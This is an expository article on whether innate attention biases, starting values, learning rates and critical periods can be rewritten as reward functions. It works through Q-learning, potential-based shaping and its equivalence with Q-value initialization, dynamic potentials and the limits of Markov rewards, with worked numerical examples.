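# Whether innate attention biases and developmental timing can be rewritten as rewards

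## What does it mean to say a developmental bias reduces to a reward?

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning driven by a single number, the reward, which is high when things go well and low when they go badly. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it as a model of how animals acquire habits and wants, and engineers use it to train software. In this model, evolution can influence what an animal comes to want by building in rewards, so that sugar is pleasant and injury is not. Evolution also acts through genes that affect how the brain's parts connect, what a newborn does before it has learned anything, which cues it learns about easily, where it looks and at what age it can learn. These influences are developmental biases. None of them looks like a reward, and the question is whether a suitable reward could have had the same effects.

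The question arises because a genome can hold only a limited amount of information. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes evolution as compressing generations of trial and error into the genome, which the growing embryo decodes into an animal that already has working abilities. If rewards can specify everything that wiring, attention and timing do, the genome needs to encode only rewards; otherwise it needs room for the others too.

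### The parts of a learner

At any moment an animal is in some *state*, which includes its surroundings and the condition of its body, such as hunger. It takes an *action*, the state changes, and a reward follows. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the odds of each action, for every state. The *value* of an action in a state is the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount* γ, a number slightly below one. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The best policy collects the most discounted reward.

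An animal does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Suppose the animal takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The *prediction error* is the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

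The maximum runs over the actions open in s′. The animal then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, and α is the *learning rate*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this method in simulated animals. They had to set a starting table of random values very close to zero, a learning rate, a discount of 0.99 and a small chance of acting at random. These are all part of the *learner*, which is everything that turns experience into behaviour except the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the number r to what happens. Some theories of the brain similarly separate a reward system containing innate values from the circuits that learn, but the definitions do not depend on those theories.

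Food is in the outside world, but the reward signal arises inside the animal, as Singh and colleagues stress. Evolution can therefore set the reward function just as it sets the learner. That function can reward more than food and mating. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A good reward function also doesn't simply copy reproductive success. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal whose fitness grew only when it had eaten, but which could not eat while thirsty, and tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly.

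### One update rule with separate slots

Most artificial neural networks start from random weights and learn by a general-purpose method. Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, objects that this practice decides the old dispute over inborn knowledge by engineering fiat. A fairer test would let simulated evolution choose what to build in, and for that purpose Grimmer writes a learning rule whose heritable parts stand apart:

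θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηₙ P ∇L(θₙ)

Here θₙ is the list of all the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, after n updates. L is the objective, the quantity that learning increases, and ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that increases it fastest. The matrix P rescales the change to each weight, and ηₙ is the overall learning rate, which may change with n and so with age. The architecture and the starting weights θ₀ have no separate terms in the update. The architecture determines which weights exist and how they combine. Q-learning follows the same pattern, with the table replacing θ and the prediction error replacing the gradient. In both cases the reward enters only through the objective or the prediction error that stands in for it.

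The non-reward channels fill the other slots. Architecture includes the senses. Honeybees, for example, have no receptor tuned to red light, and a bee that finds sugar on a red card will afterwards visit dark grey cards as well. The starting weights include dispositions, such as a newly hatched chick's tendency to peck at small spots before any peck has brought it food. Grimmer notes that when P is diagonal, it gives every connection its own plasticity. *Associability*, or how readily an animal learns about a given cue, fits naturally here. Rats that fall ill after drinking flavoured water in the presence of a light and a noise later avoid the flavour but largely ignore the light and the noise.

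The term ηₙ represents timing. A young white-crowned sparrow copies recorded song it hears in roughly its first seven weeks but learns little from recordings after that. Those weeks are a *critical period*, a window when experience has lasting effects that later experience does not undo. One simple mechanism is *gating*, which switches learning on or off for a time, in the whole learner (through ηₙ) or in a single pathway (through a P that changes with age).

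An *orienting bias* is harder to classify. Newborns track a face-like pattern further with their eyes than a scrambled one. This tendency could be a starting weight on looking, which experience might later change, or a fixed reflex, which would make it part of the architecture. Either way, it affects learning by changing which experiences reach the update rule.

### The question in exact form

Grimmer and Singh and colleagues have each modelled half of what evolution can do. Grimmer's simulated birds have a fixed objective, the logarithm of the chance of surviving the next predator, while their genes vary the starting weights and the learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues take a learner A and search for the reward function that gives A the highest average fitness across a range of environments. In one experiment their search covered 54,000 reward functions. (The learner was not wholly fixed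 even there, since they scored each reward at its best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid.)

Suppose evolution alters one non-reward slot of a learner A, turning it into A′, and leaves its reward function R unchanged. The resulting bias reduces to a reward if some other reward function R′ would make the original learner A do what A′ does given R. Such an R′ is a *recast* of the bias. This definition leaves open which reward functions may count as R′ and what "doing what A′ does" requires.

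### The ladder of permitted rewards

The strictest rule allows only a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward gives sugar on the tongue the same value on the first day of life as on the thousandth.

A *history-dependent reward* may also depend on age or past experience. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a search for rewards in small grid worlds. One of the winning reward functions gives the agent reward for the first object it picks up, the first it drops and the first it toggles in each episode, but not for later ones. Its reward for views, by contrast, becomes available again about every 258 steps. The reward in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends on age, as the weights of its three motivational components rise and fall over the course of training.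 Fifteen numbers describe the schedule, and an evolutionary search chose them according to how well agents trained under it performed on the task reward alone.

A *learner-reading reward* may depend on the learner's own values or weights as well. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a method that keeps redesigning the reward to suit the learner's current policy. Learners reached the best behaviour much faster than under the rival designs, which kept the reward fixed, and the advantage was larger across a group of learners that started from different policies. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) shows the method starting with large rewards for steps towards the goal, then revising them in every episode as the learner changes.

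A bias that can't be rewritten as a Markov reward may still be rewritable as a reward from a broader class, because each broader class lets the reward function use more information. Singh and colleagues give an example with a simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and its model of the world has no memory of which corridors it has just searched. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. When it also received a bonus for actions it had not recently taken in the same place, it ate about 409. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The history in the reward made up for the memory the bird lacked, though the experiment compared the bonus with only one Markov reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) made a more direct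 comparison. It trained reward functions for grid-world agents, then limited the reward function's input to the current time step. Agents did much worse with these limited rewards than with rewards that could use information from the whole lifetime.

The boundaries between these classes can move. An age-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward if age counts as part of the state. But if the learner can also see its age, it can adopt a different policy at each age, so it is no longer the unchanged learner that the question requires. Rewards that read the learner's internal state also differ little from rewards that use the full history. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) observes that the full history of states, actions and rewards contains all the information in a learning algorithm's internal state, so a reward that uses the whole history can already depend on that state.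 We can deduce from this that reading the learner directly adds something only when its weights contain information the history does not reveal, such as random starting values, or when working out the weights from the history would take too much computation.

### Four grades of sameness

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely when two rewards are the same for one purpose and different for another. Two rewards are equivalent for a given purpose if computing the thing that matters for it, such as the best policy, gives the same result for both. The definition extends readily to pairs of a learner and a reward, and four choices of what to compute matter here.

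- *Same best policy*: the two rewards favour the same behaviour, whether or not either learner ever finds it.
- *Same final behaviour*: the two learners end up acting alike.
- *Same course of learning*: they act alike at every stage on the way.
- *Same behaviour in new environments*: they still act alike after the world changes.

Two animals can have the same best policy and still end up behaving differently, since one may die before it finds that policy or be unable to represent it. If they go through the same course of learning, they are guaranteed to end up behaving the same way, but only in the world where they learned.

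A small example, deduced from the update rule and not taken from a published experiment, distinguishes all four. A rat can press lever A, which always delivers a pellet, or lever B, which never does. Each press ends the trial, so there are no future rewards to discount, and both levers' values start at zero. The rat chooses A with probability e^Q(A) / (e^Q(A) + e^Q(B)), so a larger gap in value means a stronger preference. The altered learner is a quick rat with a learning rate of 0.4, and the original is a slow rat with a rate of 0.2. The quick rat gets a reward of 1 per pellet. The table gives the value of lever A for the quick rat, and for the slow rat under three candidate recasts.

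| Presses of A | Quick, reward 1 | Slow, reward 2 | Slow, reward 1 | Slow, falling reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the slow rat's reward doesn't change the best policy, which is to press A every time, but it does change the final behaviour. The slow rat ends up choosing A on 88 per cent of trials and the quick rat on 73 per cent. If the reward stays at 1, the rats end up behaving the same way but differ while they are learning. With the falling reward, they match at every press. That reward is 2 for the first pellet, 1.6 for the second and 1.36 for the third, and it keeps falling towards 1 (the nth pellet's reward is 1 + 0.6ⁿ⁻¹). It depends on how many pellets the rat has already received, so it is history-dependent.

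Suppose lever A then breaks after the tenth press. One fruitless press lowers the quick rat's value for A to 0.60 but the slow rat's only to 0.80, so the match fails in the new environment. A learner-reading reward restores it. Let x be 1 if a pellet comes and 0 if not. If the slow rat's reward is 2x − Q, where Q is its current value for the lever it pressed, its prediction error is 2(x − Q), twice the quick rat's. Because its learning rate is half the quick rat's, both rats make the same correction whatever the lever does. A history-dependent reward could also achieve this, but only by recording every press and computing Q from the record. The reward function would then contain a small copy of the learner, which makes it questionable how much has moved from one channel to the other.

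In practice, rewards that share a best policy can lead to very different courses of learning. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Only 5,000 made the intended policy the best one, and the speed of Q-learning still varied widely among these. They also compared two rewards on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. A reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 1 for every step both make heading straight for the goal the best policy, but learning was much faster with the penalty. When all values start at zero, a reward at the goal gives no guidance until the learner reaches it by chance, whereas each penalty lowers the value of an action already tried, making the learner favour untried ones. The advantage therefore also depends on the starting values.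 Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score attached to states, likewise keeps the best policy in every environment.

A match that holds in one environment can also fail in another. Skalse and colleagues point out that changing a reward function's values on transitions that are impossible in the current environment doesn't affect the best policy. Two rewards that differ only on those transitions therefore have the same best policy, but their best policies can differ if the environment changes and one of those transitions becomes possible.

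Zheng and colleagues observed this kind of difference between channels. They compared their trained reward functions with two methods that pass on a policy instead, one of which stores inherited knowledge in the starting weights. One of the policy methods learned faster than agents that started from scratch with the trained reward. Then they swapped left with right and up with down in the agents' controls. Both inherited policies performed badly, but new agents still learned successfully from the reward, because it depended on changes in the state and not on which action produced them. Later work shows that rewards can also be fragile. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, adding a single free "reset" action to a grid world let agents collect nearly the maximum reward an episode allowed, and their learning of the task collapsed.

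## Which innate biases are exactly equivalent to a shaping reward?

An extra reward can draw a learner away from its task, as happened with the free reset action. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with extra reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides).

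A *shaping reward* is an extra reward added to the original one to guide learning. The term comes from animal training. B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*.

### Potentials and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that never makes going in circles worthwhile. Each state s has a score Φ(s), its *potential*. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus the discounted change in potential:

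F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen simplifies the cyclist's problem to a row of states with a goal at one end, where each step loses 1 point and there is no discounting. Adding 3 points for every step towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2 points. A step back still loses 1, so each step forward and back gains 1 point in total, and going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state closer to the goal, a step back also loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. The two steps then lose 2 points in total, as they did before shaping.

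The proof for the general case adds up the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one by its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). All the intermediate terms cancel this way, so the total after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below one, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

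The learner is already in s₀ when it first acts, so its choices can't change Φ(s₀). Every policy loses this same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly best policy stays nearly best. The true value of each action falls by the potential of the state in which the learner takes it, from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Equivalence needs one more condition when trials end, because the final term doesn't vanish and the learner could gain by ending the trial in a state with a high potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes this incentive.

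Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any shaping reward without the potential form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy the best one. Unless we know more about the environment, adding a potential-based shaping reward and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes to a Markov reward that are sure to preserve the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) report that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about how states follow one another.

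An animal doesn't face every possible environment, so a bonus without the potential form may still leave the best policy unchanged in its habitat. Suppose a fish larva gets a bonus for each stretch of river it passes. If the current always carries it at the same speed and it can choose only between the left and right banks, every policy earns the same bonuses. In still water, the same bonus would favour swimming back and forth.

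Rewards that use more than the current transition can preserve the best policy in more ways. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes two such rewards that Forbes and colleagues developed. One adds bonuses and then subtracts them all before the episode ends, so it is history-dependent. The other corrects the bonus at each step using the learner's value estimates, which makes it a learner-reading reward.

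### Starting values as a reward

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping affects the course of learning exactly as a change in the starting Q-values would.

Wiewiora's theorem is about two Q-learners with the same learning rate and discount. The *shaped learner* starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the outside reward r plus the shaping reward F. The *preset learner* starts with values Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same update every time.

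The proof is by induction. At the start, the preset learner's values exceed the shaped learner's by Φ(s) in every state. Suppose this is still true just before some update, in which the learners take action a in state s and reach s′. The shaped learner's prediction error is

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The preset learner has no shaping terms, but its values contain the potentials:

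δ′ = r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest value. Taking it outside the maximum gives the term γΦ(s′), and δ′ then has the same terms as δ. Both learners correct their value by α times the same error, so the gap between them is still Φ(s). The same reasoning applies to the next update.

Suppose Φ(s) = 0, Φ(s′) = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, with no outside reward. The shaped learner's values all start at zero, and both learners move from s to s′ twice before learning anything more about s′.

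| | Shaped learner | Preset learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping reward for the move | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | none |
| Best value in s′ | 0 | 10 |
| First error | 9 + 0 − 0 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Value of the move afterwards | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second error | 9 + 0 − 4.5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5 |
| Value of the move afterwards | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Both values rise by 4.5 and then by 2.25. The shaped learner gets its 9 points as a reward, while the preset learner gets them from its high preset value for s′.

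If s′ is empty, both learners lose this optimism at the same rate. Suppose the only action possible there ends the trial. The shaped learner receives 0 − 10 = −10 for that action, and its estimate of the action's value falls from 0 to −5. The preset learner expected 10 and receives nothing, so its estimate falls from 10 to 5. In the long run, both learners value the move into s′ at zero.

Equal updates lead to equal behaviour if choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, because adding Φ(s) to every value leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora points out that almost all the choice rules in use are of this kind, including always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random actions, and the exponential rule that the two rats followed.

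Such a bias therefore passes all four tests of sameness. After any given history, the two learners are equally likely to take each action, so any course of learning is as likely for one as for the other. The proof holds for any environment, so the learners still match if the environment changes. F depends only on the current state and the next one, so a Markov reward is enough.

The biases exactly equivalent to a shaping reward are innate expectations about states. A hatchling might start life expecting warm places to be good, whatever it does there. The equivalent reward would be pleasure on entering a warm place and a matching displeasure on leaving it.

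### Why the same shaping can help or hinder

The equivalence also means that the effect of a shaping reward depends on the values it is added to. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid where the only outside reward was for reaching the far corner. They set each state's potential to its true value under the best policy, the best guidance a potential can give. This makes the shaped reward zero for every best action and negative for every other action.

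When all values started at zero, the agent learned fast, although its performance took many more steps to stabilize. When they started at 1 or at −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the best one stands out, and if they start too low, it can settle on a poor action it tried early. Starting 0.01 away from zero, which slightly underestimated the best actions, worked better than starting at zero.

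This sensitivity comes from the first update. If every value starts at Q₀, that update raises an action's value only when the reward plus γQ₀ exceeds Q₀, that is, when the reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. With γ at 0.9 and a starting value of 10, the threshold is 1, so a reward of 0.5 lowers the action's value and a reward of 2 raises it.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward for every move before the last by the same amount, which can cancel the effect of an unsuitable starting value on those moves. It can't do so on the last move of a trial, because the terminal potential has to stay at zero. They therefore expect it to work less well when trials are short or when it matters which state a trial ends in.

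The same arithmetic explains why Sowerby, Zhou and Littman found an advantage for step penalties. A penalty of 1 for every step equals a shaping reward with a constant potential of −1/(γ − 1), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The penalty therefore has the same effect as raising every starting value by 100, except on the final move. Wiewiora cites earlier results that a learner whose values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. An optimistic learner, whose values start high, needs only polynomial time when each action always has the same outcome.

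### What breaks the equivalence

An animal's choices might depend on the size of its values and not only on the differences between them. Suppose it divides its choices between two actions in proportion to their values, and the shaped learner values them at 1 and 2. It takes the better action two-thirds of the time. With a potential of 10, the preset learner values them at 11 and 12, and takes the better action only 52 per cent of the time. The two learners would still make the same updates if given the same experiences, but their different choices would lead to different experiences. A rule such as "leave the nest only if something outside is worth more than 5" could also make them choose differently.

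The theorem also requires a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network, correcting one value changes others because they share weights. If we follow the proof through, it still works for a learner whose values are a weighted sum of fixed features, as long as some setting of the weights reproduces Φ exactly. The preset learner can add those weights to its own at the start. Both learners then make the same errors and correct their weights identically. But in a network with several layers, the correction to each weight depends on the other weights, so two networks that start from different weights will change differently even if they make the same first error. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for such networks.

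A shaping reward can have an advantage over starting weights when a learner has few features. There may be no setting of the weights that reproduces a given potential, whereas a reward function can use any potential. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might therefore be useful to an agent with a restricted representation of its state.

Müller and Kudenko show that discounting can also turn a small improvement in a smoothly varying potential into a penalty. With γ at 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 11 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Because the shaping rewards telescope, the best policy doesn't change, but early in learning they discourage progress.

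The potential must also stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, studied potentials that change during learning, with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time of arrival in s and t′ the time of arrival in s′. The potential that ends one step is still the potential that begins the next, so the sum telescopes as before and the best policy survives. Engineers had assumed that a learner could not settle down until its reward did. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it can, even if the potential never stops changing.

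The equivalence with starting values fails, though, when the potential changes during learning. In the example above, let Φ(s′) rise from 10 to 20 after the first update. On the second move, the shaped learner receives 0.9 × 20 = 18, so its error is 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 and its value rises by 6.75. The preset learner's value rises by only 2.25, as before, because its starting values were set before the potential changed. The shaped learner's extra 4.5 goes only to the action it took, so it can change which action the learner prefers in s. Devlin and Kudenko proved that no table of starting values can guarantee the same behaviour. Refilling the table whenever the potential changes would erase what the learner had learned. For a single animal that keeps exploring, the difference is temporary and affects only what it tries while learning, but when several animals learn together, it can affect the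 behaviour they all end up with.

A genome can make certain states attractive at one age and not at another. This can influence learning in ways that no set of starting values can, without changing which policy is best.

### How a 2026 review sorts changing rewards

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review sorts methods that adapt during learning by how they treat the original reward. Some add a term to it, some replace it, and some redistribute it over time or rescore the same events against another goal. Others leave the reward unchanged and alter how the learner chooses actions, how it updates, or which tasks it is given. The shaping theorems apply directly only to methods that add a term. Changing how the learner chooses actions or updates is a non-reward channel as defined here.

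The review also distinguishes changing potentials by what they depend on, because that determines what the guarantee covers. If a potential depends only on time, the guarantee holds once the state includes time. If it depends on a running summary of experience, such as visit counts, the guarantee can hold if the state includes that summary. If it depends on the learner's own values or policy, any guarantee covers only an enlarged problem whose states include the learner's internal condition, which doesn't ensure that the best policy in the original environment stays the same. The guarantee fails if someone recalculates part of an old reward using a potential that did not exist when the learner earned that reward.

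Bahrpeyma separates rules that someone revises during learning from fixed rules whose inputs change, and counts only the revised rules as dynamic shaping. A potential that depends on an animal's current beliefs is therefore static if the rule linking beliefs to potential stays the same. Since an animal's genome doesn't change as it learns, we could describe every innate reward as a fixed rule whose inputs may include age and experience. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the review counts bonuses that fade on a schedule as dynamic.

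### Preferences that exist before any learning

A reward affects behaviour only by changing the learner's values or weights, and it can't do that before the first update. Until then, an animal acts only on its starting values and choice rule. So no reward, even one that depends on the learner's internal state, can affect a newborn's first look at a face or a chick's first peck.

Wiewiora's theorem is consistent with this limit because a potential that depends only on the state adds the same amount to the value of every action in that state. Before the first update, therefore, neither the shaped learner nor the preset learner has gained a preference for one action over another. A chick's tendency to peck at small spots, by contrast, favours one action over others in the same state.

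*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended potentials to actions. In its look-ahead version, the shaping reward is F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the learner takes next. The sum telescopes again, but each action's learned value now falls by that action's own potential instead of by the same amount for every action. The learner has to correct for this by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

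Suppose a newly hatched chick gets food worth 1 for pecking at a spot and nothing for pecking elsewhere, and each peck ends the trial. To favour spots, set the potential of pecking at them to 3 and the potential of pecking elsewhere to 0. If the potential enters only the reward, the chick has no preference at first, because both values start at zero. It then learns to avoid spots, because pecking at one earns 1 − 3 = −2 and pecking elsewhere earns 0. If the potential is also added to the values in the choice rule, the chick prefers spots from the start, by 3 to 0, and still prefers them after learning, by 1 to 0, which are the true values. But this changes the choice rule, which is part of the learner, so the bias has not been rewritten as a reward alone.

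When each trial is a single choice, a one-time bonus can limit the mismatch to the first attempt. Suppose a biased chick starts with a value of 3 for pecking at spots, an unbiased chick starts at 0, and both have a learning rate α of 0.5. After one peck with a reward of 1, the biased chick's value is 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2. The unbiased chick reaches the same value if its first peck at a spot also brings a bonus of 3, because 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2. In general, the bonus is the innate preference multiplied by (1 − α)/α. From then on, the two chicks have the same value for spots. This history-dependent reward, which is our own construction, takes effect only after the unbiased chick has pecked at a spot, and the chick may starve before then. The bonus also comes too late when an animal gets only one chance, as when it first meets a predator.

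Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to put advice about actions into the reward alone. Their method learns a potential from any bonus an adviser chooses. It starts that potential at zero, which they reasoned would make the correction to the choice rule zero too. They tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse with practice because it had found a loop that collected the bonus. An agent using their method learned faster than one without advice.

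In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed that the method can change which policy is best. The shaping rewards from any moment onwards telescope, leaving only the potential at that moment, which is no longer zero once the method has begun to learn. They corrected this, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They next left the reward unchanged and added the advice to the rule for choosing actions, with an influence that fades to zero over time. This agent learned faster from good advice and still found the best policy when the advice was misleading. An innate preference of this kind guides an animal's first actions and loses influence as the animal gains experience.

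### Biases that change what is best

Potential-based shaping never changes the best policy, so it can't reproduce a bias that does. If an animal keeps a behaviour that reduces its reward, even after trying every alternative many times, no potential can account for that, though another kind of reward might.

A potential can still change behaviour permanently if it keeps the animal from ever finding the best policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to find that policy only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, among other conditions that Devlin and Kudenko list, but real animals stop exploring. If the potential of s′ in the earlier example is −10, as if the animal had an innate dread of the place, the value of going there falls to −4.5 after one visit. If another action in s is worth zero, an animal that always takes the highest-valued action will never go back, even if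 there was food in s′. The shaped and preset learners both make this mistake. A lifelong aversion can therefore be exactly equivalent to a shaping reward, provided that the animal would lose it by exploring more.

### Potentials that depend on knowledge

Curiosity doesn't fit a potential attached to places, because a place is interesting when the animal hasn't been there. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add everything the learner has experienced so far to the state, which makes learning itself a decision problem (a *Bayes-adaptive* one). In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed and can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 to visit a nearby bush. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten there is something better close by. Visiting the bush changes both where the caterpillar is and what it knows. The trip is worthwhile if the caterpillar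 cares enough about later rewards.

The value of a state in this enlarged problem has two parts: how good the caterpillar's location is, judged by what the caterpillar knew at hatching, and how much better it can do because of what it has learned since. A potential φ(h) that depends on the whole history h can express both. The shaping reward is γφ(h) − φ(h⁻), where h⁻ is the history one step earlier. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a shaping reward is guaranteed to keep the best way of learning the best if and only if it has this form.

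That theorem is about designing learners. In their experiment, an outer process adjusted a network that had ten pulls to find out which of two levers gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and which 10 per cent. Only the outer process, whose role resembles that of evolution, received the shaping reward. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever lever had rewarded it first. This shaping reward helped the outer process find an optimal strategy sooner. Using the same number directly as a bonus produced networks that stuck too long with that lever, even when it was the worse one.

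The guarantee is weaker when the animal receives the shaping reward. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls, a policy that is best under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the true best. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and set the potential to the number of different levers it had tried. The agent tried more levers than without the potential and still settled on the right one. A bonus for variety in its last ten pulls made it keep switching between the rewarding lever and others.

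They also trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. When the agent received a reward for its current distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. A potential based on the current distance preserved the best policy but didn't help, possibly because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. With a potential based on the furthest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

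An innate drive to explore can therefore be a potential-based reward, but in general no set of starting values is equivalent to it. An ordinary Q-learner's table has entries only for places and actions, not for what the animal knows. Experience changes the potential of a place, so the reward behaves like Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials, which no starting table can reproduce.

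## Can some reward function produce any behaviour at all?

A fixed potential never changes which policy is best, but other rewards can. To see which behaviours they can produce, suppose first that the learner is ideal and always finds the policy with the highest total reward. Starting values, learning rates and time then make no difference.

### Paying for the right action

A Markov reward can make any fixed choice of action per state optimal. To do this for our learner, we give a reward of 0 for the chosen action in each state and −1 for any other. A learner that always takes the chosen action collects 0 in total. Each departure adds a penalty, discounted by how late it comes, and no reward is positive, so nothing can offset it. The chosen policy is therefore optimal, and it is the only optimal policy if the learner might start in any state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse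 and Abate, 2024) uses this construction and calls the problem, posed this way, "rather trivial".

Because this reward depends only on the state and the action, the chosen policy stays the best one whatever effects the actions have. That can be a weakness when those effects change. When Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right in their agents' controls, the inherited policies failed. A reward that lists actions would have failed too, because it would still favour the "left" command after that command had begun to move the agent right.

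### Sets of acceptable behaviour

Some biases allow more than one behaviour. An animal might inherit a tendency to favour one side, as in handedness, while experience determines which side. To match such a bias, a reward function would have to make several policies equally good and all others worse.

Skalse and Abate give the exact condition under which some reward function makes every policy in a given set optimal, and no others. Each state must have a list of one or more acceptable actions, and the set must contain all the policies that choose only from these lists, and no others. If such lists exist, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly these policies optimal. The condition is also necessary, because all optimal policies share the same true action values. If one of them takes an action in some state, that action has the highest value there, so any other optimal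 policy could also take it and remain optimal.

"Always go in the same direction" fails this test. Suppose an animal alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and can turn left or right in each. Let *a* be the total discounted reward it gains by turning right instead of left in the first room, and *b* the same for the second room.

| First room | Second room | Total, compared with always left | Acceptable? |
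|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 | Yes |
| Right | Right | *a* + *b* | Yes |
| Right | Left | *a* | No |
| Left | Right | *b* | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to *a* + *b*, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, all four policies have the same total.

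*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards can pick out behaviour that a single reward can't, if each comes with a minimum total that an acceptable policy must reach. In the two rooms, one reward could subtract a point for turning right in the first room and add a point for turning right in the second, scaled so that the two cancel for an animal that always turns right. A minimum of −0.5 then rules out "right, left". The opposite reward rules out "left, right". But a reward function as defined here gives the learner a single number, and adding these two rewards gives zero for every policy.

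A Markov reward also can't require an ideal learner to play rock, paper and scissors with equal odds, though for a different reason. If one move earns more than the others, the best policy is to play it every time. If all three earn the same, equal odds are optimal, but so is always playing rock.

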